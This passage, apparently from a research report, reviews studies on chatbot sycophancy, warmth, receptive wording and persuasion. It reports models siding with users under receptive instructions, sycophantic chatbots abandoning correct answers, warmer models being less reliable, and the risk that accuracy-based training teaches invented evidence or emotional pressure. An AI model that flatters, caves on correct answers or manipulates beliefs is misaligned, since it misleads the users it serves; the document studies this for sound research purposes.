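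Conlon and Schwardmann came close to this design when they compared the accuracy of people who had used a chatbot with that of people who hadn't. Their results also show why a developer shouldn't simply ask users how confident they feel. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people became more confident both in tasks with a correct answer, where they had also become more accurate, and in tasks without one.

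Some political questions have known answers, such as what the other party's supporters think. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes learning about their opponents' views on environmental policy from a chatbot playing a typical opponent. Democrats' beliefs about Republicans became 0.71 standard deviations more accurate, and Republicans' beliefs about Democrats 0.22. People whose beliefs ended up more accurate also tended to feel warmer towards the other side. However, participants were told to learn, which is easier to accept than an uninvited correction.

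These experiments measured the accuracy of people's beliefs but didn't train a model to increase it, and no published work appears to have done so with real users. The main danger of such training is that it would teach the model any method that moves people towards the right answer, even inventing evidence or applying emotional pressure. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots can argue people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as out of them, so the same skills would mislead people wherever the model, or the developer's list of correct answers, was wrong.

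Even the formula above can reward overconfidence. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in each of many claims, and 70% turn out to be true. Users who are 70% confident in every claim have an average error of 42 points, while users who are certain of every claim average only 30. Squaring the errors fixes this by penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A developer could also check the chatbot's reasons for accuracy and question users again weeks later, but that would add to the cost.

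### Whether better wording would help

If people dislike the way a chatbot disagrees more than the disagreement itself, a developer could change the wording without changing the reward. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied stance and tone separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their view or kept giving both sides, and was either full of praise or neutral.

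People were more irritated and looked for more faults when the chatbot kept giving both sides than when it adopted their view (an average score of 2.75 compared with 2.09). Praise made no significant difference to this reaction, but it did affect how authentic the chatbot seemed. When the chatbot praised people, they found it more authentic if it kept giving both sides than if it adopted their view (4.03 compared with 3.55 out of 7). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it adopted their view. But people barely noticed the praise, rating the two tones only 0.16 points apart on a seven-point scale, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of a more noticeable change in tone.

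In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of approval held in both styles.

A correction can be softened without flattery. Isley and colleagues studied receptive language, which acknowledges the other person's view and looks for common ground while still disagreeing. They showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same verdict, that the person asking was in the wrong. Receptive rewrites of human comments scored 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For AI-written replies, the gain was 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive.

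So better wording can make a blunt correction much more popular, but it helps less when a chatbot is already polite. The participants were also judging advice given to someone else. They expected that person to be more likely to listen to the receptive version, but nobody checked whether the person would have accepted the verdict.

Softening the wording of feedback can also make the judgement more lenient. Isley and colleagues tested this by giving models the same dispute twice, once from the user's point of view and once from an outsider's. A score of 0.5 means the model blamed the user equally in both versions on average, and a higher score means it blamed her less when she told the story.

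| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Be more receptive | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Answer first, then reword the answer receptively | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Both models sided with the user more when asked for a receptive answer. When they instead answered first and reworded afterwards, their answers became much more receptive and their verdicts barely changed. Developers could adopt this method now, without collecting new feedback.

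The same problem appeared in Naveed and Fain's tests, where a mildly sycophantic chatbot instructed to express disagreement very gently gave up more correct answers than the default. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models and warmer versions of them on the same questions, and found the warmer versions less reliable.

There is little sign that flattery makes a correction more persuasive. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which support for a person's view makes criticism easier to accept. But when the chatbot gave more supporting arguments, its opposing arguments and facts had no more influence on people's choices. The researchers didn't randomly vary the mix of arguments within conversations, so this is only a correlation.

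A chatbot's warmth may increase agreement most when its answer is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a small study of people using a chatbot to look up information, a warm style significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers. Just seven participants mentioned the warmth when they described the experience.
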